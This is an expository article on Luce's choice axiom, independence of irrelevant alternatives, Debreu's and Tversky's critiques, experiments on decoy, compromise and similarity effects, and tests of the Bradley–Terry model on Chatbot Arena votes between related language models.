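# Luce's choice axiom and its critics: independence of irrelevant alternatives in human preference data

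## Luce's choice axiom and Debreu's counterexample

Luce's choice axiom is an assumption about how people choose among options. If a person picks tea twice as often as coffee when a café serves only those two, then under the axiom the person still picks tea twice as often as coffee whatever other drinks the café adds. R. Duncan Luce, an American mathematical psychologist, proposed the axiom in the late 1950s, most fully in his book *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Psychologists, economists and statisticians have used it ever since, and it now underlies the standard methods for turning human judgments of chatbot answers into scores.

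Those judgments come from people who rank several answers to the same question from best to worst, or mark the better of two. Rankings can differ from person to person, and they don't show how much better one answer is than another. Nobody can rank all the answers that a language model might give, either. Developers want a single score for each answer that accounts for the rankings they have and predicts the ones they lack. For this they need a model of choice, which is a formula that converts the scores of the options into the probability that a person picks each one. They can then look for the scores that make the observed rankings most probable.

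### The axiom and the rule that follows from it

A menu is the set of options from which a person chooses on one occasion. Write P(x, S) for the probability that the person chooses x from the menu S. The choice axiom is the assumption that, for any two options x and y and every menu S that contains both,

P(x, S) / P(y, S) = P(x, {x, y}) / P(y, {x, y}).

The left side is the odds of x over y in the large menu, and the right side is the odds when x and y are the only options. Many writers call this constant-odds property independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, because the other options on the menu are irrelevant to the odds. Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name applies to voting rules, and requires that a group's ranking of x against y depend only on how the individual voters rank x against y. Luce's condition applies to a single chooser, and requires that the odds of picking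 x over y be the same on every menu that includes both.

Luce first wrote the axiom as P(x, S) = P(x, T) · P(T, S), where T is a subset of S that contains x. The probability of choosing x from S equals the probability of choosing x from T times the probability that the choice from S is in T. Dividing this equation for x by the same equation for y cancels P(T, S), so the odds of x against y are the same in S and T. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) proves that the two forms are equivalent even when some options have zero probability.

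Scores follow from the axiom in a few steps, provided that every option has some chance against every other. Take any option z as a yardstick and let the score v(x) be the odds of x over z when the two stand alone, so that v(z) = 1. In any menu S that contains z, the axiom gives P(x, S) = v(x) · P(z, S). The probabilities in a menu add up to one, so P(z, S) must be one divided by the sum of the scores. Hence

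P(x, S) = v(x) / (sum of v(y) over all y in S).

The formula also holds for a menu without the reference option z. If z is added, the odds of choosing x over y are v(x) to v(y) for any two of the original options, and by the axiom, removing z doesn't change those odds. Using a different reference option multiplies every score by the same constant, so the probabilities stay the same. Luce also proved the converse, that any choice probabilities given by this formula satisfy the axiom, so the axiom and the formula (Luce's rule) are equivalent. For example, if three options have scores of 4, 2 and 1, a person chooses them with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Without the third option, the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3, and the odds of the first over the second remain 2 to 1.

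### Pairs, rankings and noisy values

For menus of two, Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. It is usual to write it with logarithms. If u is the logarithm of v, the log-odds that i beats j equal the difference u(i) − u(j), and

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(i) − u(j)))).

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the model describes the probabilities for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n options with n − 1 free numbers. For a hundred options, that means 99 numbers instead of 4,950. This reduction depends on a strong restriction, since no set of scores can reproduce a cycle like that of rock, paper and scissors.

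The Plackett–Luce model extends Luce's rule to rankings. The person uses the rule to choose the top item from the full menu, then the second from the remaining items, and so on. With the scores 4, 2 and 1, the ranking that puts the three items in that order has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 38 per cent. The reverse order has probability 1/7 × 2/6 = 1/21.

Developers use both models to train and rank language models. A reward model is a neural network that learns from human comparisons to score answers, and developers use those scores to train a language model. Usually, the network's output for a question and an answer replaces u in the Bradley–Terry formula. Public chatbot rankings apply the same formula but give each language model a single score, and they count each vote between two answers as a match between the models that wrote them.

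Luce's rule can also be derived from a model of how the chooser decides. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone supposed that each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and that the chooser takes whichever option has the highest total at that moment. Economists call such a theory a random utility model. Thurstone assumed that the noise was normally distributed. If the noise terms are instead independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail, the model gives exactly Luce's rule. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this finding to Holman and Marley and proves that no other independent noise gives Luce's rule for menus of three.

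The result follows from a change of variable. With Gumbel noise, the exponential of minus an option's noisy value behaves like the waiting time for a random event that occurs at the rate v(x), and the option with the highest value has the shortest wait. When several such events are independent, the probability that a given one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's rule.

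This derivation relies heavily on the assumption of independent noise. Each option gets its own draw, even if two options are nearly identical. A person who craves chocolate today will probably rate two chocolate cakes highly together, and independent draws cannot represent that. Nested logit and other later models let the noise of similar options move together, so they depart from Luce's rule.

### Weaker conditions, and what pairs can test

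IIA requires the odds of choosing x over y to be the same in every menu that contains both, and it implies two weaker conditions. Under order independence, if people choose x more often than y from one menu, they do so from every menu that contains both. Under regularity, adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing any option already there.

Regularity is the hardest of these conditions to give up. It holds under Luce's rule because adding an option only enlarges the denominator. It also holds in every random utility model, whatever the noise, as long as the values do not change with the menu, because a new option can take first place away from x but can never move x into first place. A failure of regularity therefore rules out a far larger family of models than a failure of IIA does. Order independence alone does not guarantee regularity. People might split 60 to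 40 between x and y, then 70, 20 and 10 among x, y and z when z is added. The order of x and y is the same in both menus, but x's share has risen.

None of these conditions restricts the choice probabilities when every menu is a pair, because the only pair that contains both x and y is {x, y}. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, call the choice axiom vacuous for such data. Pairwise data can test the product rule, under which the odds of i over k equal the odds of i over j times the odds of j over k. If people prefer answer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent of the time. If the true figure were 70 per cent, the Bradley–Terry model would be false for these three answers. Luce and Patrick Suppes showed in 1965 that if the product rule holds for every three options,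 some set of scores reproduces all the pairwise probabilities exactly.

Many data sets mix pairs with larger menus, or lack some of the pairs. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm give an example with four options, in which the only menus are {a, b, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. Neither the axiom in its original form nor the product rule applies to these menus, but the choices can still contradict Luce's rule. If a does better against d than b does, then under Luce's rule a must have the higher score, and people must choose it more often than b from {a, b, c}. Without that menu, no pattern of choices could contradict the rule, because the three comparisons with d don't form a closed loop. Similarly, if annotators in a study compare every new answer with one fixed baseline answer, Luce's rule will fit the results perfectly whether or not it is true.

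Alós-Ferrer and Mihm turn this observation into a general test. For any closed loop of options in which each neighbouring pair shares a menu, they multiply the probabilities of choosing each option over the next, first in one direction around the loop and then in the other. Luce's rule can account for the data if and only if the two products are equal for every such loop.

### Debreu's example

The best-known objection to the axiom dates from 1960, when the economist Gérard Debreu reviewed Luce's book in the *American Economic Review*. In his example, the options were recordings of the Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony under a different conductor (Blavatskyy, 2024, *Debreu's choice model*).

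Suppose a listener chooses Debussy over either Beethoven recording with probability 3/5, and has no preference between the two conductors. If each Beethoven recording has a score of 2, Debussy must have a score of 3, since 3/(3 + 2) = 3/5. With all three records on offer, Luce's rule gives Debussy a probability of 3/(3 + 2 + 2) = 3/7.

| Menu | Debussy | Beethoven, first conductor | Beethoven, second conductor |
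|---|---|---|---|
| Debussy and one Beethoven | 3/5 | 2/5 | not on offer |
| All three, by Luce's rule | 3/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| All three, if the listener picks the work first | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Debussy is still the most popular single record under Luce's rule, but the listener, who used to prefer Debussy to Beethoven, now chooses Beethoven four times out of seven. The only change is that the shop stocks another version of the same symphony. With ten interchangeable recordings of the symphony, the probability of choosing Debussy falls to 3/23, or about 13 per cent.

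More plausibly, the listener first decides which work to hear and then picks a conductor. The second Beethoven recording would then take its share entirely from the first, as in the last row of the table. The odds of Debussy over the first Beethoven recording rise from 3 to 2 to 3 to 1, so IIA fails. Regularity holds, because no record gains from the arrival of another. Order independence also holds with these figures, but slightly different ones would violate it. If a listener chose Debussy 45 per cent of the time against one Beethoven recording, they would still choose it 45 per cent of the time against two, while each Beethoven recording would fall to 27.5 per cent. Debussy would go from the less popular record to the most popular one with no change in its own share. The same reversal occurs whenever Debussy's share against one Beethoven recording is between a third and a half.

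The pairwise figures in Debreu's example satisfy the product rule. The odds are 3 to 2 for Debussy over the first Beethoven, even between the two Beethovens, and 3 to 2 for Debussy over the second. A researcher who collected only pairwise choices would find a perfect fit to the Bradley–Terry model and no sign that it fails for the larger menu. Blavatskyy formalizes this difference with a model that keeps Luce's rule for every pair but replaces it for larger menus. For scores of 3, 2 and 2, Blavatskyy's formulas give exactly the shares in the last row.

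The example is a thought experiment that relies on the reader's sense of what a sensible listener would do. Many textbooks retell it with a commuter who can drive or take a blue bus, and who then gains the option of a red bus that is otherwise identical. Writers often credit this version to Debreu, but it appeared after his review.

Luce's rule handles duplicates correctly if every option has the same number of them. Yellott imagines a person choosing one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then choosing one from several identical cups of coffee and the same number of identical cups of tea and glasses of milk. The total probability of choosing coffee ought to be the same both times, and under Luce's rule it is, because every score in the fraction is multiplied by the same number. The rule fails in Debreu's example because only one of the two works has a duplicate.

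### Replies to the example

Luce later defended the axiom as a standard of consistency, which people can fail to meet without refuting it. In a 1977 retrospective, he wrote that perhaps its greatest strength was "as a canon of probabilistic rationality", and called it a natural probabilistic version of Arrow's principle. But a statistician who infers what people value from what they choose needs an accurate account of their choices, and a standard that people often fail to meet does not provide one. It is also hard to see what is irrational about Debreu's listener, who wants to hear Debussy three times out of five however many conductors have recorded the Beethoven.

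Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues made Luce's claim precise more than forty years later. They use the single-chooser form of Arrow's principle, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference: if some of the best options on a menu remain when the menu shrinks, those are the best options on the smaller menu. They proved that choices satisfy Luce's axiom if and only if two conditions hold. First, the options a person sometimes chooses from each menu must obey the weak axiom, so that they are the best ones under some stable preference. Second, the probabilities for different menus must be related as conditional probabilities are, a requirement they take from the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. On this account, a person first discards every option that is not among the best, then breaks the tie among the rest by Luce's rule.

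The theorem separates the part of the axiom that is ordinary rationality, the weak axiom, from the conditional-probability requirement, and Debreu's listener violates only the latter. The listener sometimes chooses each of the three records, so all three count as best and the first stage discards nothing. As Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge, the weak axiom does not restrict how the frequencies of choice in one menu relate to those in another. The conditional-probability requirement does. When the listener chooses something other than the second Beethoven from the full menu, Debussy's share is 3/5 out of 4/5, or 3/4. The requirement is that this equal Debussy's share when the second Beethoven is absent, which is 3/5. The two differ because a listener who wanted the second Beethoven and cannot have it takes the first one, rather than spreading those choices over both remaining records.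 A defender of the axiom as a standard of rationality would have to explain, without help from the theorem, why that substitution is a mistake.

Another reply is to redefine the options as works rather than recordings. The menu then has two entries, Debussy and Beethoven, and the listener's probability of 3/5 doesn't change. This works well for exact copies, which researchers can remove from a data set before fitting a model. But the axiom provides no test of which options are copies, so that judgment needs some other basis. If researchers merge two options only because the axiom fails when they are listed separately, the axiom becomes true by definition and predicts nothing.

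Similarity also comes in degrees. Two conductors may take the same symphony at very different speeds, and some listeners will care more about that than about the choice of composer. Two chatbot answers may share a conclusion but differ in tone, or share their first half and then diverge. Merging such options discards differences that matter to people, but treating them as separate brings back part of Debreu's problem.

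The remaining defence of IIA is that it is convenient. Fang and colleagues report that critics often find it too restrictive, but that people use it anyway because it keeps the mathematics tractable. That is a reason to start with Luce's rule, but the rule may still be wrong wherever some options on a menu resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. A theory that dealt with resemblance directly would have to describe what the options have in common, as the psychologist Amos Tversky did in 1972 with his elimination by aspects model.

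## Elimination by aspects and the experiments on context effects

Elimination by aspects describes each option as a set of features, which Tversky called aspects. Two recordings of a Beethoven symphony share the aspect "Beethoven" and differ in details such as the conductor. Every aspect has a weight, a positive number for how much it matters to the chooser. In this model people do not add up the merits of each option. They shorten the menu one aspect at a time, by a procedure that Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, set out step by step:

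1. Set aside every aspect that all the remaining options have, or that none of them has, because it cannot tell them apart.
2. Draw one of the other aspects at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Drop the options that lack this aspect.
4. Repeat until one option remains, and choose it.

Write w(a) for the weight of aspect a, and T(a) for the options in the menu T that have it. The probability of choosing x from T is

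P(x, T) = sum over a of [w(a) / W(T)] · P(x, T(a)).

The sum runs over the aspects of x that some other option in T lacks, and W(T) is the total weight of the aspects that some but not all options in T have. The formula is recursive because its right side contains the probabilities for smaller menus. The recursion stops at menus of one, where the only option has probability 1.

In a choice between two options, the odds of x over y equal the total weight of the aspects that only x has, divided by the total weight of those that only y has. Aspects that both options share don't affect the odds. If no two options share any aspect, the model reduces to Luce's rule, with each option's score equal to the total weight of its aspects.

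### Two failures from one example

Suppose the weights are 2 for "Beethoven", 3 for "Debussy", and 0.02 and 0.01 for the details that distinguish the two Beethoven recordings. When all three records are on the menu, the weights add up to 5.03. The chooser draws "Debussy" with probability 3/5.03 and takes that record at once. The chooser takes the better Beethoven recording either by drawing its detail first, with probability 0.02/5.03, or by drawing "Beethoven" and then its detail, with probability 2/5.03 × 2/3.

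| Menu | Debussy | Better Beethoven | Other Beethoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debussy and the better Beethoven | 59.8% | 40.2% | not on offer |
| Debussy and the other Beethoven | 59.9% | not on offer | 40.1% |
| The two Beethovens | not on offer | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| All three | 59.6% | 26.9% | 13.5% |

Debussy's share stays at about 60 per cent in every menu, as Debreu thought it would for a sensible listener. The odds of choosing Debussy over the better Beethoven recording rise from about 1.5 to 1 in the pair to 2.2 to 1 in the menu of three, so IIA fails.

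The pairwise choices alone now contradict Luce's rule too, which they did not when the two Beethoven recordings were exactly equal. The odds of the better Beethoven over Debussy are 2.02 to 3, and those of Debussy over the other Beethoven are 3 to 2.01. By the product rule, the better Beethoven should beat the other by 2.02 to 2.01, or 50.1 per cent of the time. In Tversky's model it wins 2 to 1, because the choice between two recordings of the same symphony depends only on their small differences, which barely affect the odds against Debussy.

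Tversky's own example used trips to Paris and Rome. As Görür, Jäkel and Rasmussen retell it in *A Choice Model with Infinitely Many Latent Features* (2006), a traveller has no preference between the cities, and a second travel agency offers the same trips with a small bonus. The traveller will always choose Paris with the bonus over Paris without it, but will choose that trip over Rome without the bonus only about half the time.

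Elimination by aspects is a random utility model. In Tversky's view, the order in which a person considers the aspects is fixed on any one occasion but varies between occasions, so each order amounts to a momentary ranking of the options. Kohli and Jedidi found that adding independent Gumbel noise to each aspect's value produces this variation. If the chooser works through the aspects from the highest noisy value to the lowest, the result is exactly Tversky's model. Luce's rule then gives the probability of drawing each aspect rather than the probability of choosing each option.

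The model has had little practical use. Researchers rarely know which aspects people have in mind, and Görür and colleagues point out that inferring them from choices is hard. Different sets of aspects can also give identical choice probabilities.

### Tests with similar options

Becker and DeGroot (1974), in *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects*, reprint a 1963 experiment they ran with the economist Jacob Marschak. It gave people choices modelled on Debreu's example, with gambles in place of records. Kohli and Jedidi count the experiment among five early studies that found violations of order independence, the weaker condition that concerns only which of two options is more popular.

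Much of the other early evidence comes from choices between pairs and tests a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two. The Bradley–Terry model implies this condition, and so does any model that gives each option one score and makes its chance of winning rise with that score and fall with its rival's. The records in the table violate it. Debussy beats the better Beethoven 60 per cent of the time and the better Beethoven beats its twin 67 per cent of the time, but Debussy beats the twin only 60 per cent of the time.

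Tversky and J. Edward Russo proved in 1969 that strong stochastic transitivity is equivalent to a form of independence for pairs: if people choose A over C more often than they choose B over C, then they choose A at least as often as B when either is paired with any other option. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) review the experiments, including one by Tversky and Russo, in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* and find overwhelming evidence against the condition. In a 1961 study of money gambles, choices violated it in 25 per cent of sets of three options. The rate was 26 per cent in a 1962 study of gambles for cigarettes, and 46 per cent in 1971 when Donald Rumelhart and James Greeno asked people which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour.

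Raw counts like these exaggerate the problem, because sampling error alone will make some sets of three fail, especially where people are nearly indifferent. A fairer measure is how well a model predicts choices that were not used to fit it. Rumelhart and Greeno used three politicians, three athletes and three film stars, which makes 36 pairs. Görür and colleagues fitted several models to 35 of the pairs at a time and predicted the one left out. The Bradley–Terry model had an average error score of 4.66, compared with 17.57 for always guessing 50 per cent and 2.89 for the best possible score. A version of Tversky's model, with one aspect for each person and one for each profession, scored 3.95. Bradley–Terry therefore achieved about 88 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing, and the model with shared aspects achieved 93 per cent. Bradley–Terry was a good approximation on average,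 and part of its shortfall came from a few pairs that it predicted very badly.

The product rule fails for three gambles from a 1992 study by Barbara Mellers and others. Gamble A offered a 29 per cent chance of $3, B a 5 per cent chance of $17.50 and C a 9 per cent chance of $9.70, so all three were worth about 87 cents on average. People preferred A to B with a frequency of 0.59 and B to C with a frequency of 0.72 (the researchers converted these figures from ratings of how strongly people preferred one gamble to the other). The product rule then predicts 0.79 for A over C, but the actual figure was 0.51. B and C have similar chances of winning, so the difference in their prizes stands out, and B looks much better than C. Comparing either with A is harder because people must weigh a smaller, likelier prize against a larger, less likely one. *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (2024) builds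 a general theory on this observation, in which options with a given difference in value are easier to compare when they share features. The theory's measures of difficulty predict errors and inconsistency in choices between two options.

Differences in risk, like shared features, can make choices between pairs inconsistent with a fixed score for each option. In a 1985 experiment, Jerome Busemeyer offered people a choice between a sure amount and one of two gambles. Both gambles paid nothing on average, but the typical swing was 5 cents for one and 50 cents for the other. Against a sure loss of 1 cent, people took the low-risk gamble 75 per cent of the time and the high-risk gamble 56 per cent of the time. Against a sure gain of 1 cent, the figures were 30 and 50 per cent. The low-risk gamble's score would have to be higher than the high-risk gamble's to explain the first result and lower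 to explain the second. A difference of 1 cent is easier to notice when the typical swing is 5 cents than when it is 50, so choices involving the high-risk gamble stay near even.

In 1972, Tversky tested for the similarity effect, in which a new option takes choices mostly from the option it resembles. Eight subjects made choices in each of three tasks. Trueblood (2013) reports that all eight showed the effect with gambles, six with candidates for a scholarship, and three with patterns of dots. If each subject were equally likely to show the effect or its opposite, all eight would show the effect by chance once in 256 times, and six or more would do so about one time in seven. The gambles therefore gave good evidence of the effect, the candidates gave only suggestive evidence, and the dots gave none.

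These counts are of individuals, which matters because a similarity effect can appear in pooled data even when every person follows Luce's rule. Suppose half of all buyers prefer a luxury car to a cheap one by 9 to 1, and the other half prefer the cheap one by 9 to 1, so the two cars are tied overall. Then a second cheap car is added, which everyone values exactly as they value the first. By Luce's rule, the luxury car is now chosen by 82 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second, or 44 per cent overall, while each cheap car gets 28 per cent. The pooled odds of choosing the luxury car over the original cheap one have risen from even to about 1.5 to 1. Economists' mixed logit models attribute the similarity effect to such differences between people, whereas elimination by aspects attributes it to shifts of attention within one person. The two explanations are hard to distinguish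 using pooled data alone.

### Decoys and compromises

In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the attraction effect, which no such mixture can produce. Rieskamp and colleagues illustrate it with laptops. One weighs 6 pounds and has a 15-inch display, and another weighs 3 pounds and has a 13-inch display. A third, the decoy, weighs 3.5 pounds and has a 13-inch display. The 3-pound laptop dominates the decoy because it is lighter and has the same size display. The 6-pound laptop does not, because it is heavier. Adding the decoy raises the share of the option that dominates it, here the 3-pound laptop. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, note that Huber and co-authors found the increase whether the dominating option was initially less popular than its rival, more popular or equally popular.

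A rise in the 3-pound laptop's share when the decoy is added violates regularity. Random utility models whose values do not depend on the menu satisfy regularity, so they cannot produce the attraction effect. A mixture of people who each follow such a model cannot produce it either, because the decoy would not raise anyone's chance of choosing that laptop.

Elimination by aspects makes an even sharper prediction. Adding a decoy whose aspects are a subset of another option's leaves the other options' shares unchanged, so any attraction effect from such a decoy contradicts the model. For example, suppose "large display" has a weight of 5, "light" a weight of 4 and "very light" a weight of 1. The 3-pound laptop is both light and very light, while the decoy is only light. Without the decoy, the two original laptops split the choices evenly. With it, a chooser who draws "light" keeps the 3-pound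 laptop and the decoy, then picks the 3-pound laptop because it is also very light. The shares are therefore 50% for each original laptop and zero for the decoy.

Itamar Simonson added the compromise effect in 1989. In one study, people chose between cameras, one high in quality and price, one low in both, and one in the middle. They were roughly indifferent between any two. Luce's rule would therefore give each camera a third of the choices when people chose from all three, but they chose the middle one more often than either extreme. This violates IIA but not necessarily regularity, since the middle camera's share can fall from a half to 45 per cent and still be the largest. Random utility models with correlated noise can therefore account for the effect, but Rieskamp and colleagues prove that elimination by aspects cannot.

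Tversky and Simonson proposed another explanation in 1993. A chooser weighs each option's advantages and disadvantages against the others on the menu, and large disadvantages count disproportionately more than small ones. The middle camera is never far behind on price or quality, whereas each extreme is far behind the other on one of them. This theory explains the decoy and compromise effects but not the similarity effect. Each of the leading theories in the 1990s left out at least one of the three effects.

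### How general is the attraction effect?

Most of these experiments used consumer products or gambles. Trueblood and three co-authors looked for the same effects in a task that did not involve preferences. Students saw three black rectangles and picked the one with the largest area. Height and width took the place of price and quality, and two of the rectangles had the same average area. In the attraction experiment, with 53 students, the third rectangle was a decoy, a slightly smaller version of one of the others. The strongest type of decoy shifted choices towards the rectangle it resembled for 69 per cent of the participants analysed. In the next experiment, 69 per cent of 62 students showed the similarity effect. The compromise effect was weaker. It appeared in 66 per cent of participants, and the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

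All the menus in these experiments had three rectangles. The researchers compared a menu whose third rectangle, the decoy, favoured X with one whose decoy favoured Y. If each rectangle had a single score, the rise in X's share would require the decoy near X to have a lower score than the decoy near Y, while the fall in Y's share would require it to have a higher score. Both cannot be true, so the results are enough to reject Luce's rule. They do not show a violation of regularity, because that requires comparing a menu with a smaller one contained in it.

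Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) made the main challenge to the attraction effect in *The Limits of Attraction*. They observed that most successful demonstrations describe every attribute with a number, such as a durability of 7.2 for a toaster oven. They ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one attribute without numbers, and found no attraction effect in any of them. In one, people sampled cherry and grape drinks, and some also sampled a diluted grape drink. Adding the diluted drink lowered the share of regular grape from 53 to 39 per cent, a result of borderline significance. Samples ranged from 68 to 681 people. With 68 people in two groups, a change in share has to reach roughly 24 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the smallest studies could easily have missed a real effect.

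Their direct comparisons of numbers with pictures are more informative. In each, people chose from a menu with or without a decoy and saw the key attribute as either a number or an image.

| Study | Share of target, numbers: without → with decoy | Share of target, images: without → with decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 507 people | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gambles, 791 people | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
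| Televisions, 240 people | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

The images showed the chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel and picture quality as a photograph. When Frederick and colleagues repeated the television study with 4,033 web users, the attraction effect again appeared with numbers but not with photographs, and the drop from 53 to 35 per cent did not recur. In both gamble studies, when the options were described with numbers, the decoy raised the target's share to about what it already was with images. Presentation had evidently changed the choice between the original two options as well as the response to the decoy.

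Frederick and colleagues suggest that people tend to work out rates of exchange when options are described with numbers. For example, suppose one car does 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, a second does 35 and costs $35,000, and a third does 36 and costs $42,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 between the first two and $7,000 between the last two, which makes the second car look like good value. People can't do this calculation with flavours. Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce the attraction effects they knew of from earlier studies that used less stylised options, including the one with rectangles.

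Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same journal that they had devised the effect to test a basic assumption of rational choice theory, and that it should weaken when people have firm preferences or do not notice that one option dominates another. This is a sound defence of the original result, because a violation that occurs reliably when options are described with numbers is enough to show that regularity is not a law of human choice. But they also concede that the effect depends on how people see the options, so anyone who wants to know whether regularity fails in a new kind of data has to test it there. The similarity effect violates IIA regardless of how this dispute is resolved.

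### Choice as accumulated comparison

Sequential-sampling models do not assume that options have values before the choice begins. In Roe and colleagues' model, attention jumps between attributes, such as the quality and economy of cars, and each option gains or loses support according to how it compares with the average of the others on the attribute in view. The chooser takes the first option whose support reaches a threshold, or the one with the most support when time runs out. Two similar cars gain support together when attention falls on their shared strength, so they split the wins on those occasions, while the dissimilar car does not have to share the wins it gets from its own strength. This is the similarity effect. Options also suppress one another, because the model subtracts a multiple of each option's support from that of the others, and the multiple is larger for closer options.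 A decoy compares badly with the nearby car that dominates it, so its support becomes negative, and subtracting a negative number raises the dominating car's support. This is the attraction effect. A car in the middle is close to both extremes, so its support tends to move against theirs. The extremes therefore gain and lose support together and split their wins, while the middle car takes the rest, which is the compromise effect.

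Beyond the three effects it was built to explain, the account predicts that attraction effects grow when people deliberate for longer, and Rieskamp and colleagues cite several experiments in which they did. Eye movements give some support to the idea that people compare similar options most. Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, report that when the options included a decoy, people's eyes moved most often between the decoy and the option that dominated it. Their own model, unlike that of Roe and colleagues, counts how often each option wins a comparison on a single attribute, but it fits the three effects about as well. The success of the general approach therefore does not establish any one version of the mechanism.

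These models are also harder to fit than Luce's rule, and not every data set needs them. Rieskamp and colleagues suggest that a single score per option should be enough when the options are about equally similar and equally easy to tell apart, though they think this is unusual in consumer choice. When similarity varies but the choice set includes no plainly inferior options, they expect regularity to hold even if IIA fails, and a random utility model with correlated values can be adequate.

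## Tests of the axiom on votes about language-model answers

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type a question, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. Its leaderboard gives each model a Bradley–Terry score. Because each vote compares only two answers, the votes can be used to test the product rule, but not whether adding a third answer changes the odds between the first two.

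A test of the full axiom would need far more data. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reports Luce's estimate that even comparing the odds of two options in a menu of two and a menu of three would take thousands of choices. It also proves a general limit: the number of choices needed to guard against every possible violation grows at least as fast as the square root of d, where d is the combined size of all the menus tested. For 64 options, that square root is about 24 billion if the test covers every possible menu and about 63 if it covers only pairs. The number of votes a study needs also depends on constants and logarithmic factors, so these figures show only how fast the requirement grows.

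Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested the product rule on Arena votes without guessing in advance which pairs might break it. In logarithms, the loop condition of Alós-Ferrer and Mihm requires the log-odds around any closed loop to add up to zero. Xing used 15,001 votes that named a winner, covering 74 pairs of 32 language models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. In simulated votes that obeyed the rule, sampling error alone left 2.5 per cent unexplained on average, and rarely as much as 4.2 per cent (p = 0.008). Counting each tie as half a win for both sides weakened the result to p = 0.06. The violation is small, and no single loop of three models stood out, so this test gives little idea of where the rule fails.

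### A multiplier for near-copies

Language models come in families. A lab releases dated versions of one model, several sizes of one generation, and then a new generation. If Debreu and Tversky were right about similar options, the product rule should fail for these relatives in particular. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this with a decisiveness multiplier, k:

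log-odds that i beats j = k · (s(i) − s(j)),

where s is the score on the logarithmic scale. Bradley–Terry requires k = 1 for every pair. If k is 1.37, a pair that Bradley–Terry puts at 55 to 45 splits 57 to 43, and a 70 per cent favourite wins 76 per cent of the time.

Correlated noise would push k above 1. In Thurstone's model, if the noise in each answer's value has variance σ² and the two noise terms have correlation ρ, the noise in their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). As ρ rises, more of the noise cancels and the better answer wins more reliably. A voter who is tired of bullet points today will think less of two versions that both use them, so the choice between those versions depends on whatever else distinguishes them. Compared with unrelated pairs, whose correlation is ρ₀, the multiplier is

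k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ)).

If ρ₀ is zero, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47.

The nested logit model links this pattern in pairs to the red-bus pattern in larger menus. It puts similar options in a nest and gives the nest a number λ between 0 and 1. When a menu has only two options, both from one nest, the model divides their score gap by λ, so k = 1/λ. Suppose that A, its near-copy A′ and an unrelated option B all have the same score. With all three on the menu, the odds of B over A are 2^(1−λ) to 1. If λ is 1, this is Luce's rule and each option gets a third of the choices. As λ approaches 0, B's share approaches half and the two copies split the rest. A k of 1.37 means a λ of 0.73, which gives B about 38 per cent of the choices.

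A separate multiplier k for every pair would fit almost any result. A lopsided vote could come from a large score gap or a large k, and Xing shows that pairwise votes are not enough to distinguish the two. Bakshi and colleagues therefore sorted the pairs before using any votes. They used public names and documentation to label each pair as two versions of one model, two sizes of one generation, two generations from one lab, or unrelated. They set k to 1 for unrelated pairs and estimated one k for each of the other three categories.

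### Votes between relatives

The main data set has 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 language models, from April 2023 to August 2024. Excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes leaves 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. Votes were more decisive between more closely related models. The multipliers were 1.37 for versions (95 per cent interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for sizes (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for models from one lab (1.01 to 1.19). The interval for versions is wide because that estimate rests on only 17 pairs; the estimate for sizes rests on 49.

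Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B show the effect. The larger model won 64.7 per cent of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, but their results against shared opponents imply only 60.3 per cent. Bakshi and colleagues made the same comparison for every pair with at least three shared opponents. For unrelated pairs, the direct log-odds were 0.99 times the indirect ones, very close to the ratio of 1 that the product rule requires. The ratio was 1.28 for versions of the same model, 1.23 for different sizes of the same model and 1.10 for models from the same lab.

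The size of the effect depends on how ties are treated, because ties are more common between related models. Voters called a tie in 44 per cent of votes between versions of the same model and 43 per cent between sizes of the same model, compared with 35 per cent for unrelated models.

| Votes and treatment | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
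| 2023–24, ties as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2023–24, ties as half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
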